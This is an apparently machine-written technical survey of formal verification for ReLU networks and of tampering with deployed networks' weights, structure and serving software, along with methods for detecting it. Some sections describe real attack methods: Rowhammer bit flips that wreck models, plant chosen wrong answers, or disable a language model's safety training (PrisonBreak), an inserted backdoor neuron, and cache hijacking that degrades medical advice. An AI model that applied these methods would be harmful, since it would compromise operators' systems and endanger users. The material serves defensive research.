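# Detecting parameter tampering in deployed neural networks through formal verification

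## Neural networks, specifications and what a verifier proves

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Testing can only sample that range, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, reads in the network's stored numbers, and the proof applies only to that exact network. After engineers install the network in an aircraft or a malware filter, its numbers sit in a file or a memory chip, and someone with access to either can change them. *Tampering* is a deliberate, unauthorised change to those numbers or to the network's structure. It requires no change to the inputs, and the earlier proof no longer applies to the altered network.

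Most changes to deployed networks have innocent causes. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including storing parameters at lower precision, further training, and repairs for inputs that the network handled badly. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) names attacks as well as repairs. The mathematical problem is the same whatever the motive. An *original network* was verified before deployment, a *modified network* has replaced it, and the verifier must determine whether the modified network still does what the proof guaranteed for the original. Doing this without starting from scratch requires knowing what the original proof consisted of.

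### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network computes in layers. The first layer holds the input numbers. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies each value from the previous layer by a constant (a *weight*), adds the products and another constant (the *bias*), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant while the network is in use.

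Much of the verification literature concerns networks whose non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early and influential solver for such networks, write the computation of layer i as

V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i),

where V_i is the list of the layer's values, W_i the table of its weights and B_i the list of its biases. The output layer often leaves out the ReLU.

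A ReLU is *active* when its input z is positive and *inactive* when z is negative. Fixing the state of every ReLU removes the non-linearity, so the network becomes a single affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine. Each piece is easy to analyse, but there can be a great many of them.

The smallest network that shows all of this has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

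g(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x).

The hidden neurons have weights 1 and −1, the output neuron has weights a and b, and all biases are zero. In the original network, a = b = 1. For positive x, only the first ReLU is active and g(x) = x; for negative x, only the second is active and g(x) = −x. So the network computes |x|, which consists of two affine patches that meet at zero.

### Specifications and counterexamples

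A *specification* consists of a set X of inputs and a set P of allowed outputs. A network f meets it if f(x) lies in P for every x in X. An input in X whose output falls outside P is a *counterexample*, and one counterexample is enough to show that the network fails the specification. Yang and colleagues define a "safety property" the same way. For the small network, let X be all numbers from −1 to 1 and P be all outputs below 1.5. Since the absolute value never exceeds 1 on that range, the original network meets the specification with 0.5 to spare.

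Many specifications in the literature express *local robustness*. Suppose a network classifies images by giving each class a score. The network is locally robust at an image x₀, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to x₀ and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most δ. Here X is the box of these images around x₀, and P is the set of score lists that yield that label. The label need not be correct, so a network can be robust around an image that it misclassifies. Like any specification, local robustness constrains the network only on inputs in X.

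### ACAS Xu

Researchers have tested a large share of these methods on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in readings about the aircraft it protects (the ownship) and another aircraft nearby (the intruder), and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers had stored the right advisory for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified avionics hardware. As a prototype replacement, they trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs that score the advisories,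 and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. One of them forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. X contains the situations in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. P contains every list of scores in which the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. Their solver proved the specification for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of total running time.

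It also found counterexamples. Another specification required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated it, but after consideration the researchers accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The solver also found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and in that case the researchers planned to retrain. A counterexample shows that a network violates a specification, but someone still has to judge which of the two is wrong.

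ACAS Xu is still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which verifiers run on the same problems under the same rules. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing one network with one specification, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools settled every instance, showing that the specification holds in 139 and fails in 47. In 2017, some of these instances had taken days or never finished.

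### Bounding the output

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a violated specification satisfied. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every specification that holds. Both properties matter, because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) repeats the developers' claim that the verifier PyRAT has both. They say that the output range it computes always contains the true range, and that for ReLU networks it eventually reaches a definite answer. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs and adjusts the most promising ones to make the outputs more extreme. It declares the specification satisfied if the most extreme outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound, since the true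 range may be wider than the range the search found.

Sound verifiers usually start from bounds, the simplest of which are *interval bounds*. Given the lowest and highest value of every neuron in one layer, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the next layer could take, and so on to the output. In the small network, x lies between −1 and 1, so the inputs to the two ReLUs, x and −x, do too. After the ReLUs, each value lies between 0 and 1, and adding them gives an output between 0 and 2.

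The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so it does not prove the specification. It does not refute the specification either, because no input produces an output of 2. Both ReLUs would have to return 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval calculation misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

A *linear relaxation* keeps part of that connection. Suppose the input z of some ReLU can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Such a ReLU is *uncertain*: it may be active or inactive, depending on the network's input. The verifier replaces the exact equation y = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

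y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The points (z, y) that satisfy all three conditions form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the *triangle relaxation* its name. The graph of the ReLU runs along the triangle's two lower edges, so the triangle contains every pair of values that the real neuron can produce, along with many that it cannot. All three conditions are linear, so standard linear-programming software can find the largest output that they permit. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the method needs l and u for every neuron beforehand. The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so loose bounds in an early layer lead to large triangles in later layers.

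The relaxation is tight enough to verify the small network. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These upper bounds sum to 1 for every x, which is below 1.5, so the specification holds. The relaxation is loose in the middle of the range, where it permits an output of 1 at x = 0 although g(0) = 0. Its upper bound is still exact, because g reaches 1 at both ends of the range. In larger networks the looseness often matters. Ugare and colleagues give an example with four ReLUs in which a certain quantity must not fall below 0. It never does, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −7, which is too low to prove this.

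SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much bounds can prove on their own. It searches briefly for a counterexample, computes linear bounds over all of X, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are inconclusive. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 specifications that hold.

### Branch and bound

To get the remaining 85, a verifier has to split the problem into cases. *Branch and bound* computes a bound and stops if it is good enough. Otherwise, it divides the problem and repeats the process on each case. The bounds tend to get tighter with every division because each case covers less. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme. It remains the dominant scheme, and Ladner and colleagues credit the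 best results of 2026 to tools that combine it with linear bounds on graphics processors.

Plain interval bounds suit the worked example better than the triangle relaxation, which would leave nothing to split. The verifier first computes a bound over the whole range and gets 2. It then splits the range at x = 0 and bounds each half separately.

| Node | Inputs covered | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Upper bound on g | Outcome |
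|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 | undecided, split |
| Left leaf | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | below 1.5, settled |
| Right leaf | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | below 1.5, settled |

The two halves together cover all of X, and the output stays at or below 1 in each, so the proof is complete. The verifier can record it as a *search tree*, with a root that stores where to split X and a leaf for each half that holds its proof. A later verification of a modified network can reuse such a tree.

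In the small network, splitting the range of x and splitting on the state of a ReLU amount to the same cut, because the first ReLU's input is x itself, but in general the two strategies differ. *Input splitting* divides the set X, for instance by halving one input's range. It works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but an image has thousands, and halving one pixel's range at a time makes almost no progress. *ReLU splitting* picks an uncertain neuron and treats its active and inactive states as separate cases. The ReLU passes its input on when active and is the constant 0 when inactive, so neither case needs a triangle for that neuron. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes ReLU splitting as far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs.

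ReLU splitting can also make a verifier complete. If the search continues until every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, the network is affine on that case and linear programming gives the exact answer. Usually the search can stop much earlier. In the four-ReLU network of Ugare and colleagues, the verifier splits four times and finishes with nine nodes, five of them leaves. At each undecided node, the linear program yields a candidate counterexample, a point of the relaxed problem that violates the specification. The verifier has to check whether the real network reproduces it. At the root of their example, the candidate is spurious because it lies in the part of a triangle that no real neuron can reach, so the search continues.

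The order of the splits greatly affects the size of the tree. Each split tightens the bounds of other neurons, and some of them stop being uncertain. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that there is then no need to branch on them. The small network, for example, has two uncertain ReLUs, but fixing the sign of x removes the uncertainty in both. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to guess which neuron is best to split, and much of the research on branch and bound is about improving these guesses.

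### SAT, UNSAT and the cost of an exact answer

Many verifiers collect the conditions that a counterexample to the specification would have to satisfy, then use a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. For the small network, the conditions are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and y ≥ 1.5. The last condition is the negation of what the specification requires. If the solver returns *UNSAT* (unsatisfiable), no counterexample exists and the network meets the specification. If it returns *SAT* (satisfiable), it has found a counterexample.

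Katz and colleagues illustrate their solver on a network with the same wiring. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver adjusts one variable at a time and, without any splits, returns SAT with x = 0.5.

A SAT answer is easier for a third party to check than an UNSAT answer. Anyone can run the network on the input reported with a SAT answer and look at the output. An UNSAT answer rests on a finished search in which every leaf came out UNSAT, so one has to trust the program that searched. In the main track of the 2026 competition, however, the organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a solver that writes out the whole search tree with a short algebraic certificate of contradiction at each leaf,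 which an independent checker can then check. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs of this kind as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now most UNSAT answers rest on the verifier's own code.

Exact answers can take a great deal of computation. A network with k uncertain ReLUs has 2^k combinations of active and inactive states, and in the worst case a verifier that splits on ReLUs has to check on the order of 2^k cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

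Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in every case, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by building a famously hard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false statements by "or", and asks whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the three statements in a clause. Then the expression

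1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is, and it takes a single ReLU to compute. A final neuron adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to say whether the sum can reach n. (A few more ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The competition puts a similar construction to practical use: one of its benchmarks encodes 100 such puzzles whose answers the organisers already know, which exposes verifiers that give wrong ones.

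Typical cases are easier than the worst case. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough for bound tightening to fix all the others. A larger X can make verification much slower, because a wider range of inputs leaves more ReLUs uncertain. At one test point, their solver proved local robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1.

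Exact verification still fails fairly often on networks much larger than ACAS Xu. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers, with 10,000 robustness specifications each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per specification. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 specifications, and on 14 per cent of those for the worst network, although all six networks had been trained with methods meant to make such guarantees attainable. A timeout gives neither SAT nor UNSAT and leaves a search tree with open leaves. An operator who verifies a modified network from scratch has to repeat the whole search, with the same risk of ending without an answer.

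## How a deployed network's weights or structure can be altered

Tampering changes a network after it has been verified, so the original proof describes a different network from the one now running. Two related attacks leave the proof valid. An *adversarial input*, such as a photograph with faint added noise, is chosen to make an unmodified network fail. The weights do not change, so the proof still holds, and no such input in X can produce an output outside P. In *training-data poisoning*, someone plants misleading examples in the training data before deployment, and the network learns from them. The verifier's proof is about this poisoned network and remains true, although the specification may not cover the planted behaviour.

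Accidental memory faults and engineers' routine updates can also alter a deployed network's weights. These updates include three common methods: *quantisation* stores the weights with fewer bits, *pruning* removes weights that contribute little, and *fine-tuning* continues training on new data. Inspecting the weights alone cannot distinguish these changes from an attack. For example, quantisation that rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ moves it by at most Δ/2, and an attacker could make exactly the same changes.

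### Where an attack acts, its shape and its aim

An attacker can alter either the file that stores the network or the copy loaded into memory. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) concentrates on the file. Networks now pass through cloud storage, public repositories and automated delivery systems before reaching the machines that run them, and an attacker may be able to replace the file at each stage. An attacker with write access to the file can change as many weights as they like, and the changes survive every restart. Changes in memory are harder to make and have usually affected only a few bits. They leave the file intact, so reloading it restores the original weights.

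Duan and colleagues sort attacks by shape. Let δ be the list of differences between the modified and the original weights.

- A *sparse* attack changes only a few weights. The limit applies to ‖δ‖₀, the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- A *continuous* attack makes small shifts to many weights. The limit applies to ‖δ‖∞, the largest single shift, or to ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.
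- A *structured* attack makes coordinated changes to a whole group of weights, such as a channel or a layer.

In the small network, raising a from 1 to 1.5 is a sparse change, with ‖δ‖₀ = 1 and ‖δ‖∞ = 0.5. Adding 0.1 to all four weights is a continuous change, with ‖δ‖₀ = 4, ‖δ‖₂ = 0.2 and ‖δ‖∞ = 0.1. Setting both weights of the first hidden neuron to zero is a structured change. An attack can be small by one measure and large by another. A single flipped bit alters only one weight, so ‖δ‖₀ = 1, but it can move that weight so far that a guarantee against small shifts does not apply.

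"Structured" is a slightly misleading word, since all three classes only change numbers already in the network. Someone can also insert or delete neurons or rewire the connections, and then the two lists of weights no longer match entry by entry.

Some attackers want the network to fail on every input. Others want particular wrong answers to particular inputs, or a *backdoor*, which leaves the network behaving normally until the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Several attacks from 2026 keep the answers largely intact but make them slower or more expensive to produce.

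In their threat model, Duan and colleagues assume a fairly powerful attacker, who can read every weight of the deployed network, knows how the defence works, and may alter the file in any of the three ways within a fixed attack budget. The attacker does not have the original network or the secret keys the defence used to transform it, which sit in a protected area of the processor. The attacker also cannot interfere with the machine while it runs. Duan and colleagues exclude changes to memory after loading because these bypass every check made at loading.

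Their defence, PARDEF, first uses the keys to shuffle and rescale the network's channels without changing the function it computes. In the small network, ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), so doubling the first hidden neuron's weight and halving a leaves the output the same for every x. Swapping the two hidden neurons along with their output weights also preserves the output. An attacker can still read the weights, but has more trouble finding the most important ones. PARDEF also stores the weights in an error-correcting code, which can repair or detect some changes. When the network runs, PARDEF adds some randomness and uses extra computation on inputs where the prediction is uncertain. In tests on image classifiers, attacks succeeded less often than against earlier defences. These results cover only the attacks tested, and Duan and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, not impossible.

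### The arithmetic of a flipped bit

A computer stores a weight as a row of bits, and the damage from flipping one of them depends on what that bit stands for. Quantised networks often use signed integers in *two's complement*. If the bits are v_Q, …, v₂, v₁, the integer is

−2^(Q−1)·v_Q + 2^(Q−2)·v_(Q−1) + … + 2·v₂ + v₁,

and multiplying it by the step Δ gives the weight. The leading bit, v_Q, is the sign bit, and it is the only one that counts negatively. In 8 bits, 85 is 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the sign bit gives 11010101, which is 85 − 128 = −43.

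*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) opens with this flip and then traces another through a tiny 4-bit classifier. One of the classifier's output weights is −1/7, stored as 1111. Flipping the sign bit gives 0111, or 1. For the input (1, 1), this changes the scores of the two classes from (0, −0.14) to (0, 1), so the network picks the other class.

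Suppose the small network stores a = 1 in 4 bits with a step of 0.25. The stored integer is then 4, and an attacker who flips one bit can choose any of the four.

| Bit flipped | Stored pattern | Integer | New value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0100 | 4 | 1 |
| lowest | 0101 | 5 | 1.25 |
| second lowest | 0110 | 6 | 1.5 |
| third lowest | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| sign bit | 1100 | −4 | −1 |

For positive x, the network computes a·x, so each flip changes the slope of the right half of its graph. Only the flip to 1.5 breaks the specification, although the flips to 0 and −1 change the function more.

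Integer storage limits how far a bit flip can move a weight. Zhang and colleagues choose the quantization step so that the largest weight or bias in a layer is 2^(Q−1) − 1 steps from zero in Q-bit storage, or 127 steps in 8-bit storage. Flipping the sign bit causes the largest change, which is 128 steps in 8-bit storage, so a single flip can move a weight by at most about the size of the layer's largest parameter.

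Floating-point numbers have no such limit. A 16-bit one consists of a sign bit, five exponent bits that form an integer E, and ten mantissa bits that form an integer M. Leaving aside a few reserved patterns, its size is

2^(E−15) · (1 + M/1024).

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, give the example of 0.5, whose exponent bits are 01110, so E = 14. Flipping the leading exponent bit gives 11110, or E = 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead gives 0.500488. The leading exponent bit adds 16 to E, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. The same change makes a value of 1 infinite, because its exponent bits go from 01111 to 11111, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and invalid results.

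### Bit flips in real memory

Software can flip bits that it has no permission to write. The best-known method is *Rowhammer*, which Kim and colleagues demonstrated in 2014. It exploits a physical weakness of DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics processors (GPUs), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. When a program rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of cells, charge leaks from cells in nearby rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs to run a program on the same physical machine as the victim, which is common on shared cloud servers, but does not need access to the network's file.

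Much of the older research on neural networks simulated bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* found that flipping the leading exponent bit of a single weight could destroy up to 99 per cent of a classifier's accuracy, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable to this. Other researchers produced the flips physically, mostly in CPU memory. Networks usually run on GPUs, though, and until 2025 nobody had shown that a discrete GPU's memory was vulnerable to physically induced flips.

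Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, tested three NVIDIA cards and produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They then used four of the flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. For each flip and classifier, they made 50 attempts, each with a different weight in the faulty memory cell, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the leading exponent bit, and one of these cut the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.26 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The other two hit mantissa bits, and ResNet50 lost 0.02 percentage points. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of the accuracy, averaged over the five classifiers. The same attack did little to 32-bit weights, because none of the available flips fell on their leading exponent bit.

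These experiments ran with error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. ECC stores a few check bits with each block of data, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues expected it to stop their attack, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. But it slows processing somewhat and uses about 6 per cent of the memory, and users often leave it off.

In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, undermined that advice. With ECC off, the researchers produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiments. At that rate, some flips fall in the same protected block. The researchers found 387 pairs, which ECC detects but cannot correct, and two triples, which it can "correct" to a wrong value without raising an alarm. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about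 one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. They also obtained privileges on the protected machine that an ordinary program should not have.

Zhang and colleagues assume by default that the attacker can alter a single parameter, since precise multi-bit attacks through Rowhammer had proved slow and unreliable. They exclude attackers who can write to memory directly, but bit flips can also be used to gain that access. The attack in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory each program may use. On an A6000 without ECC, this gave an ordinary program read and write access to all of the card's memory. Someone with that access can rewrite every weight, so the number of bits that Rowhammer can flip no longer limits the size of the change.

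### A few bits in a language model

Large language models have billions of weights, and flipping one bit of one weight usually has little effect. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that random flips do not disrupt such models. But flipping certain bits does, and several research groups have built search methods that find them.

In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues looked for single bit flips that leave the weight within its layer's normal range, so that a check for extreme values would miss them. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. Before the flip, the models answered between 53 and 77 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. After one flip, every model scored zero. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent, so a score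 of zero suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers. For each model, the search found between 8 and 53 bits, any one of which could push the score below the guessing level. They report the best of three searches and evaluated on only 100 questions, but a fall from 70 per cent to zero is too large to be sampling error.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers gave some protection. When the search could use only those weights, one bit flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. Gemma3-12B needed five flips before its MMLU score fell to 4 per cent. But these quantised models still store some parameters, such as biases, as floating-point numbers. When the search included those, one bit flip was enough in all 14 combinations.

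The *SBFA* attack requires a copy of the victim's exact weights, so an operator might prevent it by keeping them secret. Secrecy may not stop a method from Almalky and colleagues that needs only the model's architecture, which companies often publish. The attacker finds vulnerable positions in a public model of the same design, and these carry over to versions fine-tuned on private data. Almalky and colleagues report that this works on six language models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

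An attack with a narrow aim is harder to notice than one that makes a model produce nonsense. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) flip fewer than 50 bits to make a model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers other questions correctly. They report only slight losses on unrelated tasks. They also describe PrisonBreak, an attack that used fewer than 25 flips to disable a model's safety training so that it would comply with harmful requests. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) reports that both attacks have worked with physical Rowhammer flips, *TFL* in ordinary computer memory and PrisonBreak on a GPU.

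The most dramatic claims come from a 2025 preprint by Yan, Lu and colleagues, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* They studied models in the .gguf format, which packs a whole model into a single file. They say that one flipped bit made a model answer ordinary questions with statements such as "humans should be exterminated". They also claim to have triggered a flip over a remote connection in as little as 31.7 seconds and to have reduced accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero. Their figures suggest that the hostile answers were part of a general breakdown. Flips selected for producing harmful output also reduced average accuracy to about 5 per cent, whereas random flips left it at 57 per cent. A panel of AI agents rated how harmful the outputs were.

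### Inserted, removed and rewired parts

All the attacks on weights described so far leave the network's layout alone. An attacker who can edit the file has no reason to stop there. Suppose someone adds a third hidden neuron to the small network, so that it computes

|x| + 20·ReLU(x − 0.9).

For every x up to 0.9, the new neuron is inactive and the output is unchanged. At x = 1, the neuron adds 20 × 0.1 = 2, which raises the output to 3, twice the limit of 1.5. The four original weights keep their values, so an inspector who compared only those weights would find no difference. An inspector who tested the network only on inputs between −1 and 0.9 would find none either. The new neuron works like a backdoor triggered by any x above 0.9.

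Disabling parts of a network can change its behaviour as much as adding parts. Some recent language models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* that a small number of experts are largely responsible for ending an answer. When they disabled these experts by hand in four models, fewer than four per model on average, outputs grew by an average of 5,912 per cent and most ran until they reached the length limit. This would raise the bill for a customer who pays by the word. Disabling 50 randomly chosen experts had a far smaller effect.

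The attack itself achieves the same result by flipping a few bits in the router's weights, so that the router never chooses those experts. The file keeps the same layout and differs only in a few existing weights, but the network runs as if those experts had been removed. A change of weights can therefore amount to a change of structure. In the small network, for example, setting a to zero has the same effect as deleting the first hidden neuron.

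Some deployments compile the network into an executable program, whose machine instructions encode both the layout of its layers and the arithmetic. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an earlier attack that used Rowhammer to flip bits in such instructions and ruined the network's outputs. Such an attack changes the function that the machine computes, even if every stored weight is correct.

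### Attacks that leave the weights intact

In the *GPUBreach* experiments, Lin and colleagues gained access to the GPU's memory and changed a single branch, an instruction that chooses between two paths through a program, in NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of networks that ran on the altered library fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Because different networks share the library, the attacker did not have to study any particular network or search for its sensitive weights.

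*JITterFlip* targets the software that manages a language model on a server, rather than the network itself. To save time, this software compiles parts of the computation while the model is running and keeps the compiled pieces for later requests. Code on the CPU decides which piece to use and when to send work to the GPU. Wang and colleagues flipped one bit of this code with real Rowhammer attacks on servers running four language models. Depending on the bit, the model either produced gibberish or gave exactly the same answers as before, 97 to 125 times more slowly. The slowdown occurs when a wrong decision about which piece to use sends the computation down a valid but very inefficient path. The slowed-down model still satisfies a specification that restricts only its outputs. Two existing defences against bit flips in language models, FaR and LM-Fix, failed to stop the attack because they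 do not cover this part of the software.

Attackers can also target a language model's cached state. While the model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each word or word fragment to avoid recomputing them. Serving software divides this store into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which user's request. Earlier attacks altered the stored results. *BlockJack*, by Wang and colleagues, instead corrupts an entry in the table, so the model continues one user's request with the stored context of another. This leaves the model's weights, the user's question and the stored results unchanged.

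An attacker who redirects their own request to someone else's blocks may learn from the answer what that person wrote. Redirecting the victim's request instead lets the attacker's text influence the victim's answer. The researchers tested this second attack on seven language models, using 248 medical scenarios drawn from patients' messages. Depending on the model and on which of five AI judges assessed the answers, between 5.2 and 41.1 per cent of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the correct ones and still appeared to fit the patient's question. The researchers also demonstrated both attacks with physical Rowhammer flips as a proof of concept. Most of the experiments ran on vLLM, a widely used serving software. Its developers confirmed the flaw in September 2026 and proposed a patch that checks the assignment of blocks to requests but slows the software somewhat.

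## Three questions about a changed network: altered, different or unsafe

Someone who suspects tampering can ask whether the stored bytes have changed, whether the network now computes a different function, or whether it violates its specification. Four changes to the small network show that the answers can differ. The original network has a = b = 1 and computes |x|, and the specification requires every output to be below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

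| Change | Output for positive x | Bytes changed? | Function changed? | Largest output on X | Specification met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) becomes 0.5·ReLU(2x) | x | yes | no | 1 | yes |
| a = 1.2 | 1.2x | yes | yes | 1.2 | yes |
| a = 1.6 | 1.6x | yes | yes | 1.6 | no |
| a = −1 | −x | yes | yes | 1 | yes |

Replacing ReLU(x) with 0.5·ReLU(2x), a rescaling of the kind PARDEF performs, changes two stored numbers but leaves the function the same. Setting a = 1.2 makes the right half of the graph steeper, but the output stays well below the limit. With a = 1.6, the input x = 1 is a counterexample because its output, 1.6, is above the limit. Setting a = −1, as a flipped sign bit would, turns |x| into −x, but the network still passes because the specification sets only an upper limit.

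Networks with identical bytes compute the same function, at least on the same software and hardware, and networks that compute the same function meet the same specifications. So if the original network met its specification and the modified one violates it, the function must have changed, and if the software and hardware are the same, the bytes must have changed too. The table shows that changed bytes do not always change the function, and that a changed function can still meet the specification.

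### Checking the bytes

An *integrity check* tests whether the stored bytes have changed. It usually uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short, 256-bit string called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer records the hash of the original network, and the operator later recomputes it and compares the two. This would expose all four changes in the table. The check is fast even for large files and requires no specification.

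The hash check requires a reference hash that the attacker cannot alter. If an attacker can replace both the network and the recorded hash, the tampered network will pass. Digital signatures make the reference easier to protect. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The developer can then distribute the signed hash with the file, and the operator only needs to be sure that the public key is the developer's.

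The operator also needs access to the file. *Remote attestation* can check some machines that the operator cannot inspect. A protected component of the machine hashes what the machine has loaded and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the operator, so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) point out in *TamperNN* that both sides must set up attestation beforehand. Many networks run on small devices without it, or behind an online service that accepts inputs and returns labels.

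### Probing a network from outside

Le Merrer and Trédan designed TamperNN, an early method, for networks that the owner can query but not inspect. Before deployment, the owner picks a secret set of inputs, called *markers*, and records the original network's label for each. Later, the owner sends the markers to the deployed network. If the network is deterministic, a single different label proves that it has changed. If all the labels match, the network may still have changed without affecting these labels.

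The best markers lie close to a *decision boundary*, where two labels are tied, because a small change to the weights can move the boundary past them. Suppose the small network labels an input "high" when its output is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. Its boundaries are at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Raising a to 1.2 moves the right-hand boundary to about 0.417, so the label changes only for inputs between 0.417 and 0.5. A random input from X falls in that range about 4 per cent of the time. A marker at 0.45 detects the change with one query, but one at −0.45 never would because its label stays the same.

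If each marker changes its label with probability p, independently of the others, then s markers detect the tampering with probability

1 − (1 − p)^s.

For a 99 per cent chance of detecting a change, the owner needs seven markers when p is 0.5 and 459 when p is 0.01. Le Merrer and Trédan compared three ways of raising p with a baseline of images drawn at random from the test set. GRID generates images of random black and white pixels, which are far from the real data, where training barely constrains the decision boundaries. WGHT adds a small random amount to every weight and keeps the test images whose labels change. BADV alters test images just enough to move them across a decision boundary.

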